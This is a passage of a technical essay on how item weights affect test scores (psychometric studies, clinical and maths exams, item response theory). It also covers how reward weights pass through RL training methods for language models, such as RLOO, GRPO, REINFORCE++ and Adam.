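Wainer went further and argued that equal weights lose little even compared with the true weights. He considered k standardised, uncorrelated measures whose true regression weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced every weight with 0.5. The variance lost on each measure is the squared error in its weight. Wainer put the expected loss at k/96 of the outcome's variance, but his proof leaves out the density of the uniform distribution. A uniform variable on an interval of width 0.5 has a variance of 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the correct expected loss is k/48.

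The corrected loss is still modest. With three measures, the true weights explain 81% of the variance on average, and equal weights explain about 6 percentage points less. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions. They rule out a true weight more than three times another, and they cannot hold for many measures, since four uncorrelated ones would on average explain more than 100% of the variance. Wainer defends the range by saying that a measure with a very small weight should be dropped anyway, thereby conceding that a weight of zero can sometimes be better than an equal one.

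Einhorn and Hogarth, who had published an influential defence of equal weights in 1975, did not support them when a sample was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the true weights were equal. Wainer disagreed because he thought the loss from equal weights would be small even then. The psychiatric data support Einhorn and Hogarth. With 861 patients, equal weights explained 12% of the variance in diagnoses and regression weights 21%.

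### When the weights do change the ranking

McClelland objected that the argument for equal weights came from regression, where weights are used to predict something else. In many decisions, weights express how much the decision maker cares about each attribute of the options. This is closer to what a designer does by making one reward ten times another. If those weights accurately describe what the designer wants, equal weights define a different goal rather than a more robust approximation of the same one. Their effect then depends on how often the two goals lead to different choices.

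In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) argues that attributes often correlate negatively in difficult decisions, because these decisions involve trade-offs. A commuter who wants a cheap and fast journey usually finds that the faster options cost more. Even if cheaper journeys tended to be faster across all conceivable journeys, the commuter would discard any option that another beat on both price and speed. Among the options left, a faster journey always costs more, so cheapness and speed correlate negatively.

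For two standardised attributes with a correlation of r and true weights of w and 1 − w, the correlation between the true evaluations and equally weighted ones is

$$\operatorname{corr} = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2\,[\,1-2w(1-w)(1-r)\,]}}$$

When r is zero and one weight is three times the other, this gives 0.89. McClelland simulated a moderate trade-off and found a correlation of −0.93 between the attributes. With the same three-to-one weights, equal weighting accounts for only 12.4% of the variance in the true evaluations. If the more important attribute has a true weight above 0.58, ignoring the other attribute works better than weighting the two equally.

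Dawes and McClelland both discuss the choice of handgun ammunition for the Denver police in the 1970s. The policymakers disagreed about the relative importance of stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The researchers Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights and used them to find a bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure people. Dawes presents this as a success for equal weighting, but he also notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and that any weights would have selected one of those eight.

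The weights could still matter a great deal within that group. McClelland reports a correlation of −0.98 between stopping power and safety. At that value, the evaluations of somebody who cares 60% about one and 40% about the other correlate at only 0.45 with equally weighted evaluations. McClelland concedes that correlation isn't quite the right measure, because the purpose is to choose well and not to evaluate every option accurately. If two nearly equivalent options swap places in the ranking, the resulting choice is barely worse.

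Such trade-offs can arise among rollouts too. If one rubric criterion rewards completeness and another rewards brevity, few answers will do well on both, and the weights will largely determine which answers rank highest.

Even a long test with positive correlations can be sensitive to its weights. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, pointed out that earlier demonstrations relied on idealised sets of items and left more complex patterns of variance unexplained. The formula above has the same weakness because it uses the same correlation for every pair of items.

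A pharmacy exam might have 25 questions on drugs and 25 on talking to patients, with correlations of 0.3 between questions on the same subject and 0.1 between questions on different subjects. If the examiner gives each drug question three points and each communication question one, the total score has a correlation of 0.94 with the number of correct answers. If the examiner assigns the same points at random across the 50 questions, the correlation is about 0.99. Adding questions brings the correlation closer to 1 when the points are random, but it stays at 0.94 when they are assigned by subject, because the exam still behaves like two components with weights of three and one.

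People who weight questions by importance are likely to assign points by subject. A designer who considers safety important will probably give extra points to all the safety questions, not to a random selection. The test's relevant length is then closer to the number of distinct abilities it measures than to the number of questions.

In a recent dispute over unweighted scores in psychology, McNeish and Wolf (2020) argued that adding up item scores without weights makes strict assumptions about the items and can bias results. Widaman and Revelle (2023), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, replied that the items need not be equally good, and that the number of dimensions they measure matters more. If one dimension accounts for the correlations among the items, a plain sum is often adequate, and it means the same thing in every study that uses it. If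 the items measure two dimensions, any single total may mislead, whatever its weights.

Very uneven weights can also change the ranking, even in a long test. Suppose one of 50 items carries as many points as the other 49 together, and r is 0.1. The correlation between the weighted and unweighted totals falls to 0.60. If that one item carries all the points, the correlation falls to 0.34. It would fall further in a longer test, because a single item would be a smaller part of the unweighted total. Giving zero weight to a random half of the 50 items has a smaller effect, leaving a correlation of 0.93.

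Negative weights are more disruptive because they bring the mean of the weights closer to zero, which increases c. With ten items, r = 0.1, seven weights of +1 and three of −1, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.54 with the unweighted total. This applies only when the negatively weighted item correlates positively with the others. Subtracting a point for a dangerous recommendation ranks answers the same way as adding a point for avoiding one, and answers that avoid danger may well be better in other respects. But if longer answers tend to satisfy more of the other criteria, a penalty for length works against the rest of the total, and its exact size matters.

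### Importance weights in clinical exams

Medical schools often ask experts to weight exam items by importance. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations. At each, they perform a clinical task, such as taking a history or prescribing a drug, while an examiner completes a checklist. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) examines the final-year exam at the University of Leeds, which had 13 stations and typically 13 checklist items at each.

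The experts who write the stations decide how much each item is worth. One item might give two marks if the candidate performs a step and none otherwise. Another might give no marks for an inadequate performance, one if it is adequate and four if it is excellent. Homer and colleagues rescored the exam with every item worth zero or one, then recalculated the pass marks by the same method.

The result changed for eight candidates, or 3% of the year group. Five passed under the simple scheme but not under the expert weights, and three did the reverse. Candidates who did not pass had to take 12 further stations, so this decision was not final. The overall pass rate was only slightly higher without the expert weights, at 89.7% compared with 88.9%.

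Homer and colleagues instead emphasise their estimate that the choice of scheme affected about 30% of borderline candidates, and 28% in an earlier year. They take one tenth of the candidates as the borderline group and assume that the changes fall within it, so the 30% is the same eight people divided by a smaller number. The percentages for the whole year and for the borderline group are both fair, because reweighting hardly affects the year as a whole but matters a good deal to a candidate near the pass mark.

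The result is also consistent with Wilks's theorem. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about 89% of candidates pass, and two sets of totals have a correlation of 0.98, roughly 3% of candidates will pass on one set and fail on the other. A study that reports only correlations or pass rates would not show these changes. Homer and colleagues criticize earlier research on clinical exams for this reason. That research had concluded that experts should spend their time on other parts of test design.

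The 3% probably overstates the effect of the weights. The simple scheme also removed partial credit, so an item that used to give zero, one or four marks now gave zero, zero or one. The loss of partial credit alone may explain some of the eight changes.

It is also hard to say which scheme led to better decisions. With expert weights, reliability was slightly higher and the checklist scores agreed more closely with the examiners' overall grades for each station. But the same examiners gave those grades while watching the same performance, so the closer agreement is better evidence that the weights reflect the examiners' judgement than that they predict who will be a good doctor. Kahraman and colleagues (2008), whom Homer and colleagues cite, provide stronger evidence from the clinical skills exam for medical licensing in the United States. Expert-weighted scores were more strongly related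 than equally weighted scores to separate measures of the candidates' clinical knowledge and of how well they documented their findings.

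## When a question's points reflect its difficulty

The experts at Leeds set their marks by deciding how much each clinical step matters, but most exam marks are set differently. A maths examiner typically gives one mark for each step of the solution, so a five-step question is worth five marks whether or not its topic is important.

Questions with more steps also tend to be harder. If a student has an independent 0.9 probability of getting each step right, the chance of completing a five-step question correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the examiner gives a mark for every step before the first mistake, the same student earns 74% of the marks on average. Right-or-wrong scoring, which automatic checkers usually provide, therefore makes long questions look harder than step-by-step marking does.

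### Marks and difficulty in real exams

In 2015, 3,865 students in England sat sample papers for a new maths GCSE as mock exams. Four exam boards each supplied an easier and a harder paper. The table groups the 195 questions from these eight papers by the marks available. Some questions combine several short parts.

| Marks available | Questions | Average share of marks earned | Lowest | Highest |
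|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 50% | 6% | 96% |
| 2 | 28 | 38% | 1% | 79% |
| 3 | 49 | 25% | 1% | 70% |
| 4 | 34 | 25% | 1% | 71% |
| 5 or more | 50 | 24% | 0% | 76% |

The average halves from one-mark to three-mark questions, then hardly changes. Pooling the papers exaggerates the drop, because AQA's papers were the easiest and contained 19 of the 34 one-mark questions. But one-mark questions also had the highest average on six of the seven papers that included any. The ranges are wide in every row, so the number of marks available is a poor guide to an individual question's difficulty.

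Marks may also follow expected difficulty more closely than actual difficulty. Maths PhD students who compared exam questions in pairs tended to judge those with more marks as harder (correlation 0.47). *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) checked judgements from the same exercise against the results of six live GCSE maths papers, each taken by more than 5,000 candidates. The correlations between judged difficulty and the average share of marks earned ranged from 0.26 to 0.57 in size. In most cases, the marks of one randomly chosen candidate would have predicted difficulty about as well. Measuring a question's pass rate is therefore a better way for a designer to find out how hard it is than relying on its points or an expert's judgement.

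### Rewarding a pass without punishing a failure

Some examiners give harder questions more weight to reward students who have mastered difficult material. *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* notes that this also punishes students who miss those questions, and Stanley and Wang made the same objection. A single weight sets only the gap between passing and failing, so increasing the reward for passing increases the penalty for failing. If a question is worth ten points, a student who fails it ends up ten points behind one who passes, which seems harsh when 95% of the class failed it too.

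Stanley and Wang's alternative gives a student q for passing an item and −p for failing it, where p is the item's pass rate and q = 1 − p is its failure rate. If 5% of students pass an item, passing adds 0.95 to a student's score and failing subtracts only 0.05. If 95% pass, passing adds only 0.05 and failing subtracts 0.95, so the item's main effect is to penalise the few who fail.

This looks like a way of weighting by difficulty, but it ranks students exactly as equal weights do. With c equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, both scores are given by

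$$s = c - p$$

Passing a question always earns q + p = 1 point more than failing it. A student's total is therefore the number of right answers minus the sum of the pass rates, which is the same for everybody. In the five-student exam, the pass rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1.8. Ben and Carla each have two right answers, so they still tie, at 0.2.

Equal weights therefore already do what the scheme was meant to do. Measured from the class average, a student who passes the 5% item is 0.95 points up and one who fails it is 0.05 points down. Giving the item ten points multiplies both numbers by ten. Subtracting the pass rate makes a difference only when students answer different questions, because the sum of the pass rates then varies from one student to another. (RLOO and GRPO also subtract an average from each reward, for a different reason.)

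Testers have considered weighting items by difficulty since at least 1931, when Ruch and Meyer wrote about it. In a long test, such weights have little effect. Suppose a test has 50 items with pass rates spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and every pair of items has a correlation of 0.1. If a right answer earns points equal to the proportion of test takers who missed the item, instead of one point, the new totals correlate at about 0.985 with the number of right answers.

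### The weighting that nobody chooses

Even when every item has one point, difficulty affects how much each item contributes to the ranking. A right-or-wrong item has a mean of p. A proportion p of the students are 1 − p above that mean, and a proportion 1 − p are p below it, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

An item's variance is largest when half the students pass (p = 0.5), and it is zero when everyone passes or everyone fails. In a class of 100, an item that five students pass separates each of those five from each of the other 95, which makes 475 pairs, while an item that 50 students pass separates 2,500 pairs.

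| Pass rate | Pairs separated in a class of 100 | Variance with a weight of 1 | Variance with a weight of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 475 | 0.0475 | 0.0429 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.95 | 475 | 0.0475 | 0.0001 |

In the last column, the examiner weights each item by its difficulty, q. Very hard and very easy items have equally small variances under equal weights, but weighting by q leaves the hard item's variance almost unchanged and makes the easy item nearly irrelevant. Variance now peaks at a pass rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

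An item's covariances with other items also shrink when it is very easy or very hard. The correlation between the 5% item and the 50% item can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who passes the first also passes the second. So a very hard item usually has a low effective weight for two reasons, and giving it many points may not make up for them. The last question on one of the 2015 maths papers was worth 8 of the 80 marks. Students earned 1.1% of those 8 marks on average, and the question's effective weight was 0.9% instead of the intended 10%.

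Examiners don't need to set every pass rate at 0.5, because the variance measures how much an item separates the whole group, and some exams need to separate only part of it. For example, an item that only 5% of candidates pass is useful for choosing the top 5%, who may be impossible to tell apart from the rest on easier items.

### Why the best weights depend on discrimination

Variance describes an item's influence on the total, but not whether that influence is any good. An item on which everyone guesses at random between two options has the maximum variance of 0.25 and tells the examiner nothing. Item response theory deals with this by modelling how the chance of a right answer depends on ability. In its two-parameter model, a student with ability θ passes item i with probability

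$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here bᵢ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, aᵢ, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

The statistician Allan Birnbaum worked out the best weights for this model in a treatment published in 1968. If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the log-likelihood of a student's answers is

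$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_i c_i a_i(\theta - b_i) + \sum_i \log\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)$$

The second sum depends on a student's ability θ but not on their answers. In the first sum, the answers cᵢ are multiplied by θ only in the term θ Σaᵢcᵢ, so two students with the same Σaᵢcᵢ get the same ability estimate. The best weight for an item is therefore its discrimination, regardless of its difficulty.

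In the model, a right answer to a hard item earns no more than a right answer to an easy one that discriminates equally well, which may seem unfair. Suppose questions B and C discriminate equally well, but C is harder. Ben and Carla both got question A right, but Carla got C right and B wrong, while Ben did the opposite. Carla's success on C is evidence of high ability, but her failure on B is equally strong evidence against it. Ben's pattern is more common than Carla's by the same factor at every level of ability, so the difference doesn't help show which of them is more able.

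The simpler Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination. It therefore ranks students by the number of right answers, as *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* explains.

Guessing brings difficulty back in, but in the opposite direction to the one that difficulty weighting assumes. Let g be the chance of passing by a guess, and let Ψ be the two-parameter probability above, read here as the chance that the student can solve the item. The chance of a right answer is then g + (1 − g)Ψ, and the best weight at a given ability becomes

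$$w_i(\theta) = a_i\,\frac{\Psi_i(\theta)}{g_i + (1-g_i)\,\Psi_i(\theta)}$$

The fraction is the probability that a student who got the question right solved it rather than guessed. For a question with four options and g = 0.25, it works out as follows.

| Chance of solving the item | Chance of a right answer | Best weight, as a share of aᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 17% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

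A correct answer to a hard item should therefore count for little from a weak student, who probably guessed, and for nearly its full weight from a strong one. No fixed set of points can do both, and giving everyone extra points for hard multiple-choice items rewards lucky guesses most.

Birnbaum's weights are best only if the model is right, and in particular if all the items measure one ability. Benton tried two such models, which let discrimination vary between items, on the Cambridge exams. Both raised the estimated reliability by about 0.01. But the median correlation with candidates' results in their other exams, which was 0.816 for plain totals, rose by only 0.0005 under one model and fell by 0.0002 under the other. When Benton split each exam in half and used one half to predict the other, the models raised the median correlation by 0.003 to 0.004, again less than the gain in reliability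 would suggest.

One reason may be that a highly discriminating item can be redundant. Benton found almost no relationship between how strongly an item correlated with the rest of its exam and the weight that best predicted other results. A high correlation may mean that the item is good, or that the other items already measure the same thing.

How well a question discriminates between candidates also doesn't measure its importance. If nearly every candidate in a pharmacy exam knows that two particular drugs are dangerous together, a question about them does little to rank the candidates. The school may still want the question to carry ten points, because the few who get it wrong could kill someone.

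### The weight-difficulty confound

A question's points can thus reflect its importance, its length, its difficulty or how well it separates candidates. This makes it hard to test whether importance weights work. Suppose a designer trains one model with exam points as question weights and another with equal weights, and the first model earns a higher exam total. If the questions with more points are also harder, the weighted training put more reward on both important questions and hard ones. The gain could come from either change, so it can't be credited to importance without further evidence. This problem, the weight-difficulty confound, arises whenever weights correlate with difficulty.

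The evidence has to come from pairs of questions that are equally difficult but carry different weights. AQA's harder maths paper from 2015 contains two such pairs.

| | Easier pair: average share of marks | Harder pair: average share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 mark | 75% | 6% |
| Worth 5 marks | 76% | 8% |

If weighting by marks works as intended, it should help a model more on the five-mark question than on the one-mark question in each column. If it only helps with hard questions, the gains should differ between the columns but not between the rows. A real comparison would need many questions in each cell. If every high-value question were hard and every low-value question easy, two of the cells would be empty, and no analysis could separate the two explanations. The same check applies to Yu and colleagues' experiment, which takes its weights from exam marks.

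The pass rates must come from the model before weighted training, because a question that most students fail may be easy for a language model. They must also be precise. Suppose every question has a true pass rate of either 25% or 50%, and the lower rate applies to three quarters of the 10-point questions but only one quarter of the 2-point questions. A designer samples eight answers to each question and selects the questions with exactly four right. All the selected questions have an observed pass rate of 50%, but the average true rate is about 38% for the 10-point questions and 48% for the 2-point ones, because more of the selected 10-point questions are harder ones on which the model happened to do well. Matching on a noisy pass rate therefore leaves some of the confound in place, though almost none would remain in this example if the designer sampled 64 answers per question and selected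 the questions with 32 right.

Two questions with the same pass rate can still differ in other ways. A five-mark question may involve more steps than a one-mark question that is equally hard, and those steps may give the model more to learn. A designer can partly allow for this by also matching questions on length and topic.

The designer could also shuffle the points among questions with similar pass rates and train a third model on the shuffled points. Hard questions would still carry more points on average, but the points would no longer follow importance. The designer would then score all three models with the original points. If the model trained on shuffled points beat the equal-weights model by as much as the model trained on the original points did, the gain would not be due to importance.

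## How a question's weight acts on each training update

Doubling the reward for a question doesn't necessarily double the question's influence on training. The update also depends on how often the model already gets the question right, and some training methods remove the weight before updating the parameters.

### From the reward to the update

Suppose a correct answer to a question earns a reward of v, an incorrect answer earns nothing, and the model's pass rate on the question is p. Under the REINFORCE rule, the baseline averages out of the update, and incorrect rollouts drop out because their reward is zero. Let μ_right be the rule's gradient term averaged over correct rollouts and μ_wrong the same term averaged over incorrect ones. A proportion p of the rollouts are correct, so the average update is

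$$g = v\,p\,\mu_{\text{right}}$$

Incorrect rollouts still matter, because the gradient terms of all rollouts average to zero:

$$p\,\mu_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{wrong}} = 0$$

Now split p μ_right into two parts, (1 − p) · p μ_right and p · p μ_right. By the equation above, the p μ_right in the second part equals −(1 − p) μ_wrong. Substituting it gives

$$g = v\,p(1-p)\,D, \qquad D = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

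D is the direction that makes correct rollouts more probable and incorrect ones less probable. The number in front of it, v · p(1 − p), is the question's effective weight in the update. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) both use this expression to compare training methods.

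The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a right-or-wrong test item. In a test, a question worth v points contributes v²p(1 − p) of its own to the variance of the total scores. In the training update, the points are not squared, so the pass rate can outweigh them more easily.

The factor is proportional to the number of ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, as it is in a class of students. Among eight rollouts, four right answers give 16 pairs, seven right answers give 7, and eight give none.

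### A valuable question with a weak pull

Suppose a designer trains a model on two pharmacy questions. A correct answer to a question about a dangerous dose earns 2, and the model gets it right 90% of the time. A correct answer to a question about storing a drug earns 1.2, and the model gets it right half the time. Their effective weights are

$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18 \qquad\qquad 1.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

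The storage question has a smaller reward than the dose question, but its effect on the training update is two thirds larger. For the dose question to have the larger effect, its reward would have to exceed 3.3, or 30 if its pass rate were 99%.

These figures compare only the coefficients of D, which differs in length and direction from one question to another. The coefficients also change as the model learns. A 10-point question with a pass rate of 50% has an effective weight of 2.5. Once its pass rate rises above about 97%, its effective weight is smaller than that of a 1-point question that the model gets right half the time.

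### What each method does to the weight

RLOO keeps the weight. For a group of k rollouts, of which a proportion p̂ are correct, its update is

$$g_{\text{RLOO}} = v\,\frac{k}{k-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)\,\hat D$$

where D̂ is the difference between the average gradients in that group. Doubling v doubles the update.

GRPO removes it. The rewards in the group are v or 0, so their standard deviation is v√(p̂(1 − p̂)). Dividing by it gives

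$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{v\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{v\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}\,\hat D = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\;\hat D$$

If three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.29 and each incorrect one −0.77, whether the question is worth 1 point or 10. Bay and Yearick prove the unweighted form of this result and call it the group-standard-deviation identity, because the number left in front of D̂ is the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong marks. The identity is exact for a group of any size in which the answers are neither all right nor all wrong. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which leaves a negligible trace of v.)

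*VeriGate* (2026) treats the same cancellation as a benefit. Its rewards come from a model that scores each step of a solution and might drift towards higher scores for everything. The paper proves that multiplying all of a question's rewards by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves the normalised advantages unchanged. Inflating the scores in this way therefore creates no learning signal, but neither does multiplying them by an importance weight.

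REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so every question in it has the same divisor. A question worth five times as much as another keeps that ratio, but multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the divisor by ten, so the updates stay the same. The table gives the number in front of D for the dose question, then the storage question, assuming large groups and a batch of only these two questions.

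| Rewards (dose, storage) | RLOO | GRPO | REINFORCE++, group mean first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.09, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.61 |
| 2 and 1.2 | 0.18, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| 10 and 1.2 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.14 |
| 20 and 12 | 1.80, 3.00 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50 |

The three methods agree on the ratio in the second row by coincidence. GRPO multiplies the exact gradient of each question's pass rate by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 for the dose question and 2 for the storage question, and the designer's rewards of 2 and 1.2 have the same ratio. In the third row, the designer has made the dose question far more valuable, but GRPO still gives the storage question more influence on the update.

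Small groups further weaken GRPO's updates, especially when the pass rate is extreme. With eight rollouts per question, the average factor falls from 0.30 to about 0.21 at a pass rate of 90%, and from 0.50 to about 0.46 at 50%. At 90%, 43% of these groups contain only correct answers and so produce no update, whatever the reward. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of the problems in Big-Math would produce no update with groups of eight, and 17% would produce none even with groups of 64. Their estimate uses the set's 215,608 maths problems, with pass rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B.

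The plain version of REINFORCE++ subtracts the batch mean rather than the group mean. With rewards of 10 and 1.2, the batch mean is 4.8. A correct answer to the storage question then scores 3.6 below the baseline and an incorrect one 4.8 below it, so both get negative advantages. In a large batch, the average update is still almost exactly proportional to v · p(1 − p), because the baseline averages out. But any single update pushes down the probability of every sampled answer to the storage question, including the correct ones.

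This push makes the sampled answers less probable, so other answers become more probable. Decugis and colleagues studied a related imbalance by giving failures more weight than successes. This made the model's choices more random, and too strong a bias towards failures could block learning. They did not test importance weights, but a low-valued question in a high-valued batch has the same kind of imbalance.

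### Why Adam hardly notices a common multiplier

An optimiser turns the update g into a change in the parameters. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies g by a learning rate. Under SGD, doubling every reward in RLOO has the same effect as doubling the learning rate.

Most training uses an optimiser called AdamW instead. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as the default for language models, which reinforcement learning has inherited essentially unchanged. AdamW combines an older method, Adam, with a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average u of the squared gradient. With a learning rate of η, it moves the parameter by

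$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{u}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, m becomes 10 times as large and u becomes 100 times as large. The square root of 100 is 10, so the two changes cancel, as the original paper, *Adam* (2014), points out. AdamW's shrinking step doesn't depend on the gradient, so it leaves the cancellation intact.

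*Unit Scaling* (2023) shows that the cancellation is exact only if ε is zero and the multiplier stays constant over all training steps. In practice ε is nearly zero. Decugis and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁸ in their coding runs, so it matters only for extremely small gradients. The multiplier does not stay constant if the designer changes the scale of the rewards partway through training. If the scale increases, the larger gradients produce larger steps until the running averages catch up, which takes roughly 20 steps if u keeps 95% of its old value at each step and roughly 1,000 if it keeps 99.9%.

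Adam preserves relative weights better because it receives only the combined gradient of a batch. Raising the reward for the dose question alone changes the mix of gradients, and therefore the direction in which the parameters move. But Adam normalises each parameter's update separately, and the proof in *Unit Scaling* allows a different constant multiplier for every parameter. If the dose question were the only one that affected some group of parameters, its weight would cancel there too. A question's weight therefore matters under Adam to the extent that other questions affect the same parameters.

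The choice of optimiser may become less uniform. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that SGD matched or outperformed AdamW in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, across several models and algorithms, while using up to 15.7 gigabytes less memory. If a designer switched to SGD, the overall size of the rewards would matter again.

### Penalties and clipping

A penalty for drifting from the original model can also make the overall scale of the rewards matter. This penalty is usually a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to them, and Adam cannot undo this because it receives only the sum of the reward and penalty gradients. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, note that the best policy under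 such an objective depends on the reward and β only through their ratio.

The multiplier affects the ratio of reward to penalty only if normalisation doesn't remove it. Plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward before normalising, so larger rewards weaken the penalty. The version that subtracts the group mean first, which Hu and colleagues recommend for complex reasoning tasks, keeps the penalty as a separate term. Normalisation removes the rewards' common scale before the penalty is added, so multiplying all the rewards by ten changes nothing. Many recent runs, including all four experimental setups in Heckel and colleagues, have no penalty, so the issue doesn't arise.

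Gradient clipping is the other common exception. It shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a limit, which was between 0.1 and 1.0 in the experiments by Heckel and colleagues and by Decugis and colleagues. Suppose the limit is 1.0 and two successive batches have gradients of length 0.05 and 0.2, so the second is four times as long as the first. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 makes the lengths 0.5 and 2, and clipping cuts the second to 1, so it is only twice as long as the first. If the rewards were multiplied by 100, clipping would cut both gradients to 1, and the two batches would count equally.

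Gradient clipping can reduce the effect of weighting between questions in different batches. A batch with many valuable questions tends to have a large gradient, which clipping may shrink to the same size as other batches' gradients. Within the batch, the valuable questions still contribute a larger share of the gradient.

### Methods that weight questions by pass rate

A designer can replace v with any function of the pass rate. Heckel and colleagues tabulate the resulting factors, as do Decugis and colleagues, who cover more than 20 methods. The table below gives some of these factors at three pass rates, without constant multipliers.

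| Method | Factor in front of D | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Power 2 | p(1 − p)² | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Linear-R | 1 − p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sqrt-R | √(1 − p) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Plateau-R | 0.5 if p < 0.5, otherwise as GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

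RLOO and GRPO treat a question with a 10% pass rate the same as one with a 90% pass rate, while Power 2, Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R all favour the harder question. None of these factors reflects a designer's judgement of how important a question is, but experiments with them show how much the number multiplying D can affect the trained model.

Heckel and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with no prior training in reasoning, to solve arithmetic puzzles. Its success rate started at 2.5%. RLOO, GRPO and Uniform-R raised it to about 74%, while Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R raised it to about 80%. All the methods performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. After that, the three methods that favoured hard questions kept improving while the others levelled off. Three separate runs of Linear-R gave nearly the same result, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to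 chance.

Uniform-R is the most informative comparison. It gives hard questions even more weight than Plateau-R does, but it gives easy questions the same weight as hard ones, and it did no better than GRPO. So the improvement seems to have come from shifting weight away from easy questions, not simply from larger updates on hard ones.

Part of the gain came from groups in which every answer was wrong. RLOO and GRPO ignore these groups, while the three better methods make all the sampled answers less probable. When Heckel and colleagues removed these updates from Plateau-R, training became less stable and the final result was worse, though still better than GRPO's. The updates also caused trouble on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the untrained Llama-3.1-8B succeeded only 1.3% of the time and groups with no correct answers dominated the update. Heckel and colleagues had to exclude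 these groups for the first 50 to 100 steps under Plateau-R and Linear-R. Plateau-R then finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

The advantage disappeared when the model was already competent. On the MATH benchmark, an instruction-tuned Llama model with three billion parameters rose from 38% to between 53% and 56% under every method. A fourth experiment, with a model already trained on worked reasoning, found no notable difference either. Heckel and colleagues attribute the MATH result to a shortage of questions with a low but non-zero pass rate late in training, which leaves weighting by pass rate with little effect.

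In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 questions, GRPO with groups of eight raised the hardest quarter to an average pass rate of 99%, compared with 88% without its division by the standard deviation. But each question had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect another. Some of the gap may also come from larger steps, because the standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update.

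Decugis and colleagues trained much larger models on competitive programming problems and tested them on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems. Their baseline is Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division, so it has the same factor as RLOO. Their own method, FADE, moves the focus from hard questions to easier ones as the average pass rate rises, and gives failures more weight when the model's choices become too uniform.

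| Method | 7B model: one attempt | 7B model: best of 100 | 32B model: one attempt | 32B model: best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| Power 2 | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% |

"Best of 100" is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 100 attempts. Favouring hard questions with Power 2 helped the smaller model but not the larger one. A factor that helps on one kind of problem can evidently do harm on another. On AIME 2024, a maths competition outside the training data, the larger model's success rate was 41.2% with Power 2 and 58.4% with Dr. GRPO.

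In the same paper, Decugis and colleagues conclude that most of a question's improvement comes from updates on other questions. In a run on software engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 44% to 74% on tasks the model had trained on and from 44% to 77% on tasks it had never seen. A question's weight may therefore only partly control how well the model learns that question. The reward for the dose question may also affect the model's answers about storage, and vice versa, more than the isolated calculation suggests.

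### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, approach the same problem from the spread of the rewards. They study reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and give each answer a score. Their main theorem says that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

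$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

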